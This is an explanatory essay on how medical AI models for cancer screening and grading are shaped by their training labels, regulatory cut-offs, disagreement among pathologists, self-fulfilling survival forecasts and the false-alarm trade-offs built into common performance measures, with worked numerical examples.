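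H. Gilbert Welch, a senior researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, has said that people really want an AI test to answer "Who's likely to die from breast cancer?", because those are the people doctors could help. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes him with approval. Welch is right that a diagnosis is a poor substitute for what matters, but training on recorded deaths would not produce the test he wants. Suppose a radiologist found a small, aggressive tumour in 2012, and surgery and chemotherapy cured the patient. In a database of deaths, she has the same label as a woman who never had cancer. A model trained on those labels could learn that tumours like hers are safe, just as Caruana's model learned that asthma was safe. Training on advanced cancer has the same drawback, since early treatment stops many tumours from reaching that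 stage. The ideal target would be women who would die without extra care but live with it, but medical records can't show who they are.

As a compromise, Badal and colleagues suggest models that predict the risk of each breast cancer subtype separately, so that doctors can match care to the likely severity. Some risk tools do not distinguish ductal carcinoma in situ from invasive cancer, so they are likely to maintain overdiagnosis or make it worse. Predicting subtypes seems the most practical option because laboratories can report them within months, although pathologists do not always agree on them. Developers could then check the model against interval and advanced cancers as those data come in.

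### A five-year risk score from one mammogram

In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorised Allix5, a program from the Texas company Clairity. It uses the four standard images from a screening mammogram to estimate a woman's percentage chance of developing breast cancer or receiving a diagnosis within five years. It does not look for existing cancer. Clairity trained it on biopsy-proven cancer within those five years, according to the FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces.

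Five years is a compromise. A shorter period yields fewer cancers to learn from, and a longer one means waiting longer for data and gives a less urgent warning. Older risk calculators and treatment guidelines often use five years too, which makes the scores easy to compare. Mammo Risk, a competing product for 3D mammograms, gives three-, four- and five-year risks (RadNet, *DeepHealth Receives FDA Clearance for Mammo Risk*). The FDA cleared it in November 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk*, 2026). A cut-off means little without its time horizon, because a woman's five-year risk of 3% would be a three-year risk of 1.8% if her risk were spread evenly over time.

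Allix5's estimate also ignores the chance that a woman will die of something else first. This hardly matters for a healthy woman of 45, but a woman of 82 with heart failure could get a high score for a cancer she is unlikely to live long enough to develop.

Clairity tested the program, Allix5, on 77,511 exams from 44,112 women at five American sites. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks people, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person who has the predicted event higher than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Allix5 got 0.70, above the required minimum of 0.64, which was based on older risk models. The AUC fell to 0.66 when the analysts removed 439 exams from women whose cancer was found in the follow-up to that same mammogram, so part of the original score came from detecting existing cancers rather than predicting future ones.

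Sellers class a score below 1.7% as average risk, from 1.7% to 3% as intermediate, and above 3% as high. The FDA's summary links both cut-offs to guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Those guidelines typically recommend extra screening or other preventive measures above such levels. Both cut-offs are older than the software. The lower one comes from an American trial of the drug tamoxifen in the 1990s, which admitted women aged 35 to 59 if a questionnaire-based calculator put their five-year risk at 1.66% or more, roughly that of an average woman of 60. The higher one matches the level at which the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, considers preventive drugs likely to do more good than harm. Both cut-offs therefore reflect judgements about drugs, but sellers now apply them to a score that may lead to extra scans.

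They also give an odd result, because "average" describes only a minority of the exams in Clairity's study. When the analysts divided those exams into ten equal groups by score, the fifth-lowest group had a mean score of 1.99%, so well over half of the exams must have scored above the 1.7% limit for "average".

The model's highest scores overestimated risk. Among women without a current cancer, the top tenth had a mean predicted risk of 8.65%, but only about 5.7% developed cancer. The FDA considered this tolerable because guidelines recommend action at risks well below 5%, and it required a warning on scores above that level. That makes sense for a doctor who only wants to know whether a patient is above the threshold for action, but a woman deciding whether to take a drug with unpleasant side effects may care a great deal whether her risk is 6% or 9%.

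*AI tools for predicting breast cancer risk are heading straight to consumers* (WFSU News, 2026) reported that by October 2026 a company was marketing this kind of analysis directly to the public. The FDA had authorised Allix5 as a prescription device, but the family doctor Kenny Lin, whom Schwitzer quotes, writes that the digital health company Everlywell charges $249 for the test and requires no doctor's order. Buyers are told to discuss the result with their own doctors, who then have to decide what to do.

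Lin mainly objects that nobody knows whether more accurate risk prediction improves patients' lives. In trials, preventive drugs such as tamoxifen and raloxifene reduced breast cancer diagnoses but not deaths from breast cancer. It is also unclear whether women who get a high score exercise more or drink less as a result. Welch adds that extra scans lead to more biopsies and overdiagnosis. A low score can also be dangerous, because a woman may take it as permission to skip screening. In *When Medical AI Works Well*, de Melo-Martín (2026) argues that even an accurate forecast can turn a healthy person into a "patient-in-waiting" who feels irresponsible if she declines further tests.

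The test could be useful despite Lin's objection. Doctors might use it to offer MRI scans to women whose cancers mammograms would miss, and a trial could show that this saves lives. But Clairity has shown only that its program predicts diagnoses moderately well, and $249 is a lot to pay for that when the benefit is still unknown.

### Survival forecasts that come true because doctors act on them

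Models that predict survival have a further problem, because survival depends on treatment. In an invented example, two groups of 100 cancer patients have the same disease, and in both groups 60% of patients survive with treatment and 30% without it. In the past, doctors treated 90 patients in group A but only 50 in group B, perhaps because group B lived further from the hospital. A developer trains a model on these records, and the hospital decides to treat only patients with a predicted survival above 50%, to spare the others a gruelling therapy that seems unlikely to work.

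| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated before the model | 90 | 50 |
| Survived before the model | 57 | 45 |
| Model's forecast of survival | 57% | 45% |
| Treated after the model | 100 | 0 |
| Survived after the model | 60 | 30 |

The forecasts were correct for the way doctors used to treat these patients, but using them leads to 12 more deaths. Group B's poor outlook came entirely from undertreatment, and the new rule takes away the treatment the group did receive. Anyone who checks the results afterwards will see that group B did badly, as predicted. The model even appears to have improved, because the wider gap between the groups raises its AUC from 0.56 to 0.65.

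Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) analyse this pattern mathematically in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if some group then does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both. In their example, a hospital uses radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients near the end of life. To reduce overtreatment, it reserves radiotherapy for patients with the longest expected survival, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

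The proofs cover a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient. The example of groups A and B relaxes the first assumption and produces the same harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects.

Doctors already use forecasts in this way. In small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This can be humane, because it can spare patients from spending their last weeks in hospital without benefit. But a poor outlook doesn't necessarily mean that a patient will gain little from treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model rules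 out this treatment for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse, and doctors may never notice that improved machines could now save some of them.

Checking calibration helps only a little, because helpful models go out of calibration as well as harmful ones. In the example, the model predicted 45% survival for group B and only 30% survived, which would alert a careful observer. But if doctors give preventive drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer people have heart attacks than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. Doctors either treat the same patients as before or have changed treatment only where it has no effect.

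This makes it risky for regulators to rely on monitoring a model's accuracy. The FDA requires Clairity to keep checking how well Allix5 performs in use. If high scores led women to take drugs that prevented cancers, the program would seem to overestimate risk, and someone might mistakenly adjust it to give lower scores. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend also tracking treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, ideally in a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model.

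*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That may help where doctors have treated some patients despite a poor forecast. But treatment decisions influence nearly every outcome in cancer care, so the model would have little left to learn from.

A better remedy is to change the target and predict each patient's survival with treatment and without it. Both groups in the example would then get the same pair of forecasts, 60% and 30%, and there would be no case for withholding treatment from group B. To estimate such pairs reliably, developers need randomised trials or records good enough to show why doctors treated some patients and not others. If the hospital could treat only 100 of the 200 patients, the forecasts would give it no reason to prefer either group, and its staff would have to find a fair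 way to choose.

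## Who decides what counts as cancer in the training data

Once a developer has chosen "breast cancer" as the training target, somebody has to decide which women in the records had it. That decision can rest on a single reader, a panel, a biopsy or several years of follow-up. All four methods leave some patients out and depend on how people judge borderline cases.

### Four ways to make a label

The cheapest label is one specialist's verdict on each image or slide, and a model that learns from it also learns that specialist's habits.

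A panel evens out individual habits, but its members have to settle their disagreements by discussion or by vote, and the final label doesn't show that they disagreed. Sometimes they can't agree at all. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten breast biopsies on which local groups of pathologists had failed to reach a consensus. Thirteen British and Irish experts then read the slides and met online twice to discuss them. A developer with such cases has to force an answer or drop them, and dropping them leaves the model untrained on hard cases that will still come up in the clinic.

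A biopsy result is a pathologist's opinion of what is on a slide, though it seems more reliable because a laboratory has examined the tissue. Doctors also order biopsies only when they find something suspicious enough to test. If two radiologists overlook a tumour on a woman's mammogram, she has no biopsy, and the mammogram may go into the training set as healthy.

Missing labels can also distort a model's test results. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a model with a true sensitivity of 75%. Its measured sensitivity rose to 85% when easy cases were more likely to be labelled, and fell to 63% when hard cases were. The usual correction is to give more weight to tested patients who were unlikely to be tested, so that someone with a one-in-ten chance of a test counts as ten people. This recovered the true figure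 in the simulations, but it works only if everyone has some chance of being tested, and women with clear mammograms almost never have a biopsy. For routine blood tests, Corbin and colleagues suggest withholding the model's advice at random, so that doctors still order some of the tests it would have discouraged. The equivalent in screening would be to biopsy a random sample of women who seem healthy, which no ethics committee would allow.

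Researchers therefore wait to see who develops cancer. Follow-up catches many of the tumours that readers missed, but it loses women who move away or stop attending. It also mixes tumours that were visible on the mammogram with tumours that started growing afterwards.

### How long to wait, and in which country

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), McKinney and colleagues had to make these decisions for two countries. They tested an earlier version of Google's mammography system on mammograms from 25,856 British women and 3,097 American women. Compared with the original readers' decisions, the system reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 points in the British data, and false negatives by 9.4 and 2.7 points respectively.

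A British woman's mammogram counted as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within 39 months, the same window used in the later study by Kelly and colleagues. The American window was 27 months, to match a gap of up to two years between screenings. If a mammogram looked clear but a biopsy confirmed cancer 30 months later, the same image would therefore be labelled positive in Britain and negative in America.

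Both windows are reasonable because each fits the local schedule, but the longer one counts more tumours as missed by readers when they were too small to see or did not yet exist. The comparison between the system and the human readers is still fair within each country, since both were scored against the same labels, but it would be unwise to compare British sensitivity with American sensitivity.

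National practice also affects who gets a biopsy. In the United States one radiologist usually decides whether to recall a woman, whereas Britain uses a second reader, and American radiologists recall roughly twice as many women. More recalls lead to more biopsies of small, doubtful abnormalities, and some of these come back as cancer. A British woman with the same abnormality might never have a biopsy, and if the abnormality never grew, the training data would label her "no cancer".

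Despite these differences, a version of the system trained only on British images still made fewer errors of both kinds than the American radiologists when the researchers tested it on the American images. Tumours seem to look much the same in both countries, so the definitions probably matter most for borderline cases.

### When pathologists read the same slide

Both windows rely on biopsies, so they rely on pathologists. Joann Elmore, an American physician, led two large studies of how often pathologists agree.

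The breast study, published in 2015, used 240 biopsies with one slide each. Three experts read every slide separately and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis. Before they met, all three had given the same diagnosis for 75% of the biopsies. Then 115 practising pathologists from eight American states each read 60 of the slides, which produced 6,900 readings. About 75% of these matched the experts' consensus, but the rate varied widely by category:

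- Invasive cancer: 96%
- DCIS: 84%
- Atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer): 48%
- Benign without atypia: 87%

Pathologists gave a milder diagnosis than the experts in 35% of atypia readings and a more serious one in 17%. They also gave a milder diagnosis in 13% of DCIS readings. A slide on the border between atypia and DCIS could therefore enter a training set as "cancer" or "not cancer" depending on which pathologist read it, and the woman might have surgery or just extra check-ups for the same reason.

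The second study covered moles and melanoma. It grew out of a biopsy of Elmore's own skin, which three pathologists interpreted in three different ways, from benign to invasive melanoma. For *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues recruited 187 pathologists from ten states. Each read 48 biopsies from another set of 240. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same glass slides again without knowing they had seen them before. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each would usually lead to.

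| Class | Same pathologist, second reading | Two different pathologists | Match with expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |

Hiring one excellent labeller may not solve the problem, because the first column shows that pathologists often disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. When they looked again at a mole they had called moderately abnormal, they gave it the same rating only about a third of the time. The wording varied even more. On average, each biopsy received ten different diagnostic terms, and 36 pathologists used 18 terms for a single slide, although many of those terms would have led to the same treatment.

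Both studies overstate how often patients receive a disputed diagnosis, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. The pathologists also had only one slide per biopsy and couldn't ask a colleague. Elmore and colleagues adjusted their results to the mix of skin biopsies that laboratories normally receive, and estimated that an expert panel would confirm about 83% of diagnoses. But they estimated that the panel would reclassify 16% of invasive melanoma diagnoses into one of the two mildest classes. Developers collect many cancer cases, so their training sets may be closer to these studies than to ordinary practice.

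The panel can also be wrong. In the breast study, the researchers had no evidence that the experts' diagnoses predicted what happened to patients any better than the other pathologists' did. The melanoma team also tried two other reference standards, based on the most common answer among specially trained participants and among all participants. Under each of the three standards, more than 40% of readings in the middle classes disagreed with the reference. When the vote was tied, as it was for 12 biopsies under one of these standards, the team chose the more severe diagnosis. That rule is reasonable, but it is also a value judgement because it treats a missed melanoma as worse than unnecessary surgery.

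Developers train models on consensus labels. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* describes 240 breast slides. Three experts read the slides independently, then agreed on a diagnosis for each in meetings and webinars. Another 87 pathologists read slides from the same collection, so the researchers knew how much opinions differed, but a single consensus label doesn't record that disagreement.

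### Adamson and Welch on learning without a gold standard

The dermatologist Adewole Adamson and H. Gilbert Welch described the consequences for AI in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2019, and repeated the argument for a general audience in the *Miami Herald* in "Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment".

A model learns by comparing its answers with an outside standard, which for cancer is usually a pathologist's reading. A pathologist sees cells at one moment, but doctors and patients want to know how a tumour will behave. Healthcare IT News quotes the view that there is "no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer, because clinicians care about tumours destined to cause symptoms. How the cells look nearly always matches how the tumour will behave when it is large and obvious, but often doesn't when it is tiny and early.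 Pathologists disagree on those early cases.

A model trained on such labels will be more consistent than people, since it gives the same slide the same answer every time. Health Imaging reports that Adamson and Welch expect this consistency but don't think it necessarily brings the diagnosis closer to the truth. A doubtful diagnosis could even look more certain than it is, because a patient who asked the same software for a second opinion would always get the same answer.

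Adamson and Welch also expect AI to increase overdiagnosis, because software that spots fainter abnormalities will lead to more biopsies and leave pathologists with subtler irregularities to judge. Their prediction depends on how services use the software. A service could set a stricter threshold, or use the software only to reduce recalls. But training the software on "any cancer detected" makes overdiagnosis more likely.

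Adamson and Welch propose that a diverse panel of pathologists read every biopsy used for training and give it one of three labels: unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, or disputed. Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* presents this as an alternative to labelling every biopsy either "cancer" or "not cancer". Patients with disputed biopsies could discuss gentler treatment with their doctors, and researchers could follow them to learn how disputed lesions behave. Adamson and Welch add that these patients should feel more optimistic about their prognosis than patients whose biopsies the whole panel would call cancer.

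The proposal would keep information that developers now throw away, but the size of the middle group depends on the size of the panel. Suppose each pathologist has a 90% chance of calling a slide cancer. Three independent readers will be unanimous about 73% of the time, but ten will be unanimous only about 35% of the time. A hospital could move many patients from "cancer" to "disputed" just by adding readers. Storing the votes themselves would avoid this problem and would also distinguish a slide that nine out of ten pathologists call cancer from one that splits them evenly.

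Disagreement among pathologists is also an imperfect guide to danger. They may all agree that a small tumour is cancer even though it would never have harmed the patient. And since they often disagree about thin invasive melanomas, some disputed moles will be deadly. Using three labels would make a model reflect what pathologists see more accurately, but the labels would not identify which tumours are dangerous.

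### Why nobody can label overdiagnosis

*Lost in digitization* distinguishes overdiagnosis from a false positive, which is an error that further tests can expose. An overdiagnosed abnormality meets the criteria for disease, so more tests only confirm it. None of the 12 digital pathology studies in that review explicitly reported how much overdiagnosis there was.

Researchers estimate how common overdiagnosis is by comparing groups of women. In an invented example, they invite 100,000 women to screening, don't invite another 100,000, and follow both groups for decades. If 3,300 women in the first group and 3,000 in the second are eventually diagnosed with breast cancer, screening has probably overdiagnosed about 300. But nobody can tell which women those were, because nearly all the women with cancer were treated. A woman who is well 20 years after her operation may have been cured or may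 never have been in danger, and her medical record looks the same in both cases.

Whether a cancer is overdiagnosed depends on both the tumour and how long the patient would otherwise have lived. Two women of 70 could have identical slow-growing tumours that would cause symptoms in 15 years. If one would have died of a stroke at 78 and the other would have lived to 95, only the first is overdiagnosed. No examination of the tissue could tell them apart, so a model could at best give a probability. Badal and colleagues add that the definition itself is unsettled, and ask whether an invasive tumour with a very low risk of coming back should also count as an overdiagnosis.

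Carter and colleagues suggest two partial ways round the problem. One uses autopsies, which sometimes reveal breast cancers in women who never had symptoms and died of something else. Developers could train a model to distinguish these cancers from those that made women ill. The labels would be unusually good, because the women with harmless cancers are known to have died of other causes. But Carter and colleagues warn that cancers found at autopsy may differ in important ways from those that screening overdiagnoses. The dataset would also be hard to build, since it would need scans and tissue samples as well as the cause of death.

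Carter and colleagues also suggest using trials of watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor low-risk cancers and treat them only if they progress. A model could search the participants' records for patterns that people can't see. They do not expect ordinary research to produce such a model, because that research focuses on sensitivity and specificity under existing definitions of cancer.

When they wrote, no trial of this kind in DCIS had reported results. The American COMET trial published its first results in December 2024. It randomly assigned 957 women with low-risk DCIS to either standard care (surgery with or without radiotherapy) or regular monitoring, with surgery if the disease progressed. After two years, 5.9% of the women in the surgery group and 4.2% of those in the monitoring group had invasive cancer in the same breast. By the trial's standard, monitoring was no worse than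 surgery, at least in the short term.

These two-year results are encouraging for women who would rather avoid an operation, but they are not enough for developers deciding how to label DCIS. The disease can take a decade or more to become invasive. Many women also did not follow their assigned plan: 82 of the 484 in the monitoring group had surgery for DCIS, and only 264 of the 473 in the surgery group did. Most women in both groups reported taking hormone-blocking drugs, so the monitoring group's results do not show how untreated DCIS behaves.

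The two groups also got their labels in different ways. A surgeon who removes DCIS sends all the tissue to a pathologist, who sometimes finds a small invasive cancer that the needle biopsy missed. In a monitored woman, a cancer like this isn't counted until it shows up on a scan. Some of the extra cancers in the surgery group may therefore reflect a more thorough search.

Similar trials in Europe had trouble recruiting. The British trial, LORIS, closed early, and the Dutch-led LORD trial stopped assigning women at random and let them choose between monitoring and treatment. Monitoring can still produce useful labels, such as "became invasive within five years" or "still stable after ten". A model trained on those labels would be a real improvement on one trained to treat all DCIS as cancer, as long as nobody reads "stable after ten years" as "harmless".

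### Low-grade prostate cancer and the word "cancer"

Doctors disagree about whether to call some prostate disease cancer, even when they agree about what is on the slide. Pathologists grade prostate cancer from 1 to 5 by how far the glands have lost their normal structure. Grade group 1, also known as Gleason 6, is very common in older men and rarely causes harm. Many AI systems learn to grade from slides that specialists have graded. The training slides for PANDA, an international competition that published its results in 2022, came from a Swedish hospital and a Dutch one. One experienced specialist graded the Swedish slides, while the grades for the Dutch slides came from the original pathology reports.

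The urologist Scott Eggener and colleagues argued in 2022 that doctors should stop using the word "cancer" for grade group 1 prostate disease. Supporters of the change point out that the disease almost never spreads when no higher grade is present. In a review of about 14,000 men whose removed prostates seemed to contain nothing worse, only 22 had cancer in their lymph nodes. Pathologists re-examined the 19 of those cases with slides still available and found a higher grade in every one. Supporters also say that the word "cancer" frightens men into surgery or radiotherapy, which can leave them impotent or incontinent. As of 2021, about 40% of American men with low-risk disease still did not choose monitoring.

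The pathologist Jonathan Epstein and the urologist Adam Kibel replied that the change would be bad science and bad for patients. Under the microscope, grade group 1 invades the surrounding tissue as other cancers do. A needle biopsy samples only a small part of the prostate, and surgeons who remove the gland often find a higher grade that the needle missed. A man who hears that he doesn't have cancer may skip the check-ups that would catch a higher-grade tumor. Opponents add that even without a new name, monitoring has become much more common since 2014, when about a quarter of low-risk American patients were monitored, so better advice may be enough.

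In 2026 the two sides still disagree, though both accept that pure grade group 1 is nearly harmless and that most men who have it should be monitored. They differ on whether a name should describe how cells look or how a disease behaves, and on whether it is worse to frighten a man into an operation he doesn't need or to reassure a man who has a hidden tumour. Examining more tissue will not settle these questions, but research could show how many men would stop attending check-ups under a new name, and the case for renaming would be much stronger if the number were small. There is a precedent in thyroid disease, where in 2016 an international panel removed the word "carcinoma" from the name of one low-risk tumour.

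Renaming a condition would not change the output of a model that has already been trained. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, give an extreme example of how closely a model can reproduce the definition behind its labels. Intensive-care doctors score liver function using fixed cut-offs for bilirubin, a pigment that the liver clears from the blood. A model given bilirubin values learned the cut-offs and ignored everything else. When the researchers removed bilirubin from the inputs of a neural network that had been trained with it, the network gave almost every patient a score of zero. Prostate grading has no formula that simple, but a grading model also learns to reproduce the criteria of the people who labelled its training data, and it will keep applying those criteria after they change their minds.

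The effect depends on what the developers stored. If a model reports each grade separately, a hospital can change the wording on the screen without changing the model, but if it reports only "cancer" or "no cancer", its measured performance changes immediately. Suppose a laboratory tests such a model on 1,000 biopsies, of which 600 are benign, 150 are grade group 1 and 250 are higher grades. The model flags 30 of the benign biopsies, 140 of the grade group 1 biopsies and 240 of the higher-grade biopsies.

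| | Grade group 1 is cancer | Grade group 1 is not cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 380 of 400 | 240 of 250 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 96% |
| False positives | 30 of 600 | 170 of 750 |
| Specificity | 95% | 77% |

The software and the slides are the same in both columns, but 140 correct answers have become false alarms. Raising the threshold might not help much, because nobody trained the model to tell grade group 1 from the higher grades. The developers would have to retrain it with the new labels, which is fairly easy if they kept the original grades. If they kept only "cancer" and "no cancer", pathologists would have to read the slides again.

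Renaming grade group 1 as something other than cancer would create a harder problem for models that mark individual glands, because the glands that make up grade group 1 also appear in grade group 2, mixed with more abnormal ones. The same kind of gland would be "not cancer" in one man and part of a cancer in another, depending on what lay elsewhere in the prostate. Developers of models that read prostate MRI scans have often avoided the issue by counting only grade group 2 and above as positive, under the name "clinically significant" cancer, which is in effect a judgement about which men a scan should find.

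## How performance measures and thresholds weigh missed cancers against false alarms

Once developers have settled the labels, they can count a model's missed cancers and false alarms. To compare models on those counts, they need to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. Every threshold implies such a number, and so do most measures researchers use to compare models, although many people who report those measures never consciously chose one.

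### From harms to a threshold

Suppose a model gives a woman a probability p of having breast cancer, and a screening service must decide whether to recall her. If she has cancer, recalling her brings a benefit B, mainly earlier treatment. If she is healthy, it does a harm H, such as two weeks of worry and perhaps a needle biopsy. Both quantities compare recall with leaving her until the next screening round, so B is also what she loses if the service misses her cancer. For women like her, the average gain from recall is pB − (1 − p)H. Recall therefore does more good than harm when

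p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. If finding a cancer does 49 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. Conversely, a threshold of t implies that finding one cancer does as much good as (1 − t)/t false alarms do harm.

| Threshold | False alarms worth accepting to find one cancer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 3% | 32 |
| 2% | 49 |
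| 1% | 99 |

Few doctors think in terms of H and B. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) suggests asking a doctor for the largest number of biopsies worth doing to find one cancer. A doctor who answers "ten" accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, which is a threshold of 10%.

Doctors can weigh missed cancers against false alarms very differently for the same disease. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. A common recommendation is to do the extensive operation when the risk is 10% or more. But *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians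 in several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. At 5%, a surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, compared with 1.5 at 40%. Differences in surgical risk between hospitals may explain some of that range, but such a wide range probably also reflects different values.

The rule assumes that the predicted probabilities are right. In a test on 894 women, 23% more tumours were malignant than ADNEX predicted. When the researchers still counted one missed cancer as nine false alarms and searched for the cut-off with the lowest weighted total of the two, they got 6% instead of 10%.

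### Two settings of one model

In an invented example, a service screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. Its model can run at setting A, with 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity, or at setting B, with 90% for both.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 48 | 54 |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 6 |
| False alarms | 398 | 994 |
| Women recalled | 446 | 1,048 |

Setting B finds 6 more cancers than setting A and raises 596 more false alarms, or about 99 for each extra cancer. The averages are much lower, at about 8 false alarms per cancer found for setting A and 18 for setting B. A manager willing to accept 20 might therefore approve setting B without realising that the six extra cancers each come with about five times that many. Likewise, a doctor who answers the question about biopsies should be thinking of patients near the threshold.

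Switching from A to B means recalling 602 more women, six of whom have cancer, so their average risk is about 1%. By the threshold rule, the service should recall them only if its threshold is below 1%.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit turns the same reasoning into a score for a whole model. With n people tested, TP true positives and FP false positives, it is

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

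The last factor is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of finding one cancer. At a threshold of 2% it is 1/49, so the harm of setting A's 398 false alarms offsets the benefit of finding about 8 of its 48 cancers, leaving a net benefit of 39.9 per 10,000 women. Setting A therefore does as much good as a test that found about 40 cancers and raised no false alarms. Vickers and colleagues compare this to calculating profit for an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars, and who has to convert one currency before subtracting.

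In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a way to repeat the calculation across many exchange rates. They tried it on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, two nearby glands. An analyst picks a threshold, treats everyone at or above it as positive, counts the true and false positives, works out the net benefit, and repeats this at other thresholds. Plotting the net benefit at each threshold gives a decision curve. The analyst also plots lines for acting on everybody and for acting on nobody, because a model that does worse than either policy is not worth using at that threshold.

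Here are some points on the curves for the two settings, as net cancers found per 10,000 women. Recalling nobody always scores zero.

| Threshold | Setting A | Setting B | Recall everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46.0 | 49.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.8% | 44.8 | 46.0 | −20.2 |
| 2% | 39.9 | 33.7 | −142.9 |
| 5% | 27.1 | 1.7 | −463.2 |
| 12% | −6.3 | −81.5 | −1,295.5 |

Setting B is better at 0.8% and setting A is better at 2%. The curves cross at almost exactly 1%, the average risk of the 602 women whose recall depends on the setting. Above about 10.8%, recalling nobody would be better than using either setting.

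*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) contrasts decision curve analysis, which needs very little information, with a full decision analysis, which requires outside data on costs and on the consequences of missed disease. The researchers studied 740 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer. About a quarter of the men had cancer. Using a statistical model to decide who should have a biopsy did better than a biopsy for every man at thresholds from about 10%, and better than no biopsies at thresholds up to about 90%. The researchers guessed that most men's thresholds would fall between 10% and 40%, so they could recommend the model without knowing any one man's preference.

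### Exchange rates hidden in common measures

Researchers more often report measures that have no explicit exchange rate. Applied to the two settings, these measures give conflicting answers.

| Measure | Recall nobody | Setting A | Setting B | False alarms equal to one more cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 95.9% | 90.0% | 1 |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.19 | 0.10 | About 10, starting from setting A |
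| Youden's index | 0 | 0.76 | 0.80 | About 166 |
| Net benefit at 2% | 0 | 39.9 | 33.7 | 49 |
| Net benefit at 0.8% | 0 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 124 |

Accuracy is the share of all people whom a model classifies correctly. It counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and because cancer is rare in screening, a service can score 99.4% by recalling nobody. Real algorithms can come close to recalling nobody. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a mammography contest in 2023, and *RSNA AI Challenge Models Can Independently Interpret Mammograms* gives results for 1,537 of the entries, which had a median sensitivity of 27.6% and a median specificity of 98.7%. An algorithm with both of those figures would find about 17 of the 60 cancers in the example, yet its accuracy of 98.3% would be higher than that of either setting. The ten best entries combined reached a sensitivity of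 67.8%. In its press release, RSNA (2025) called the algorithms' performance excellent, a word that fits this combination better than it fits the typical entry.

Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, can weigh missed cancers far more heavily than false alarms, although it looks even-handed. If 60 of 10,000 people screened have cancer, finding one more cancer raises sensitivity by 1/60, while one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/9,940. One cancer therefore counts as much as about 166 false alarms (9,940/60). Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that this rate changes with how common the disease is. It would be 9 in a clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, and 3 in a research collection where a quarter of the mammograms show cancer. A developer who used the index to set one threshold on such a collection and another on screening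 data would be applying two very different value judgements, even if their own views had not changed. Some people might defend a rate of 166, but they should have to give their reasons.

The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged people who really have the disease. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, describe it as most helpful when false positives and false negatives matter equally. But starting from setting A, a model could find six more cancers and raise about 57 more false alarms without changing its F1 score, a rate of nearly 10 false alarms per cancer. For a model with an F1 score of 0.5, the rate would be only three. The better the model scores, the fewer extra false alarms it takes to cancel out the benefit of finding one more cancer, which makes no clinical sense.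 A variant, F2, is meant to give sensitivity more weight, but at setting A its rate is still only about 13.

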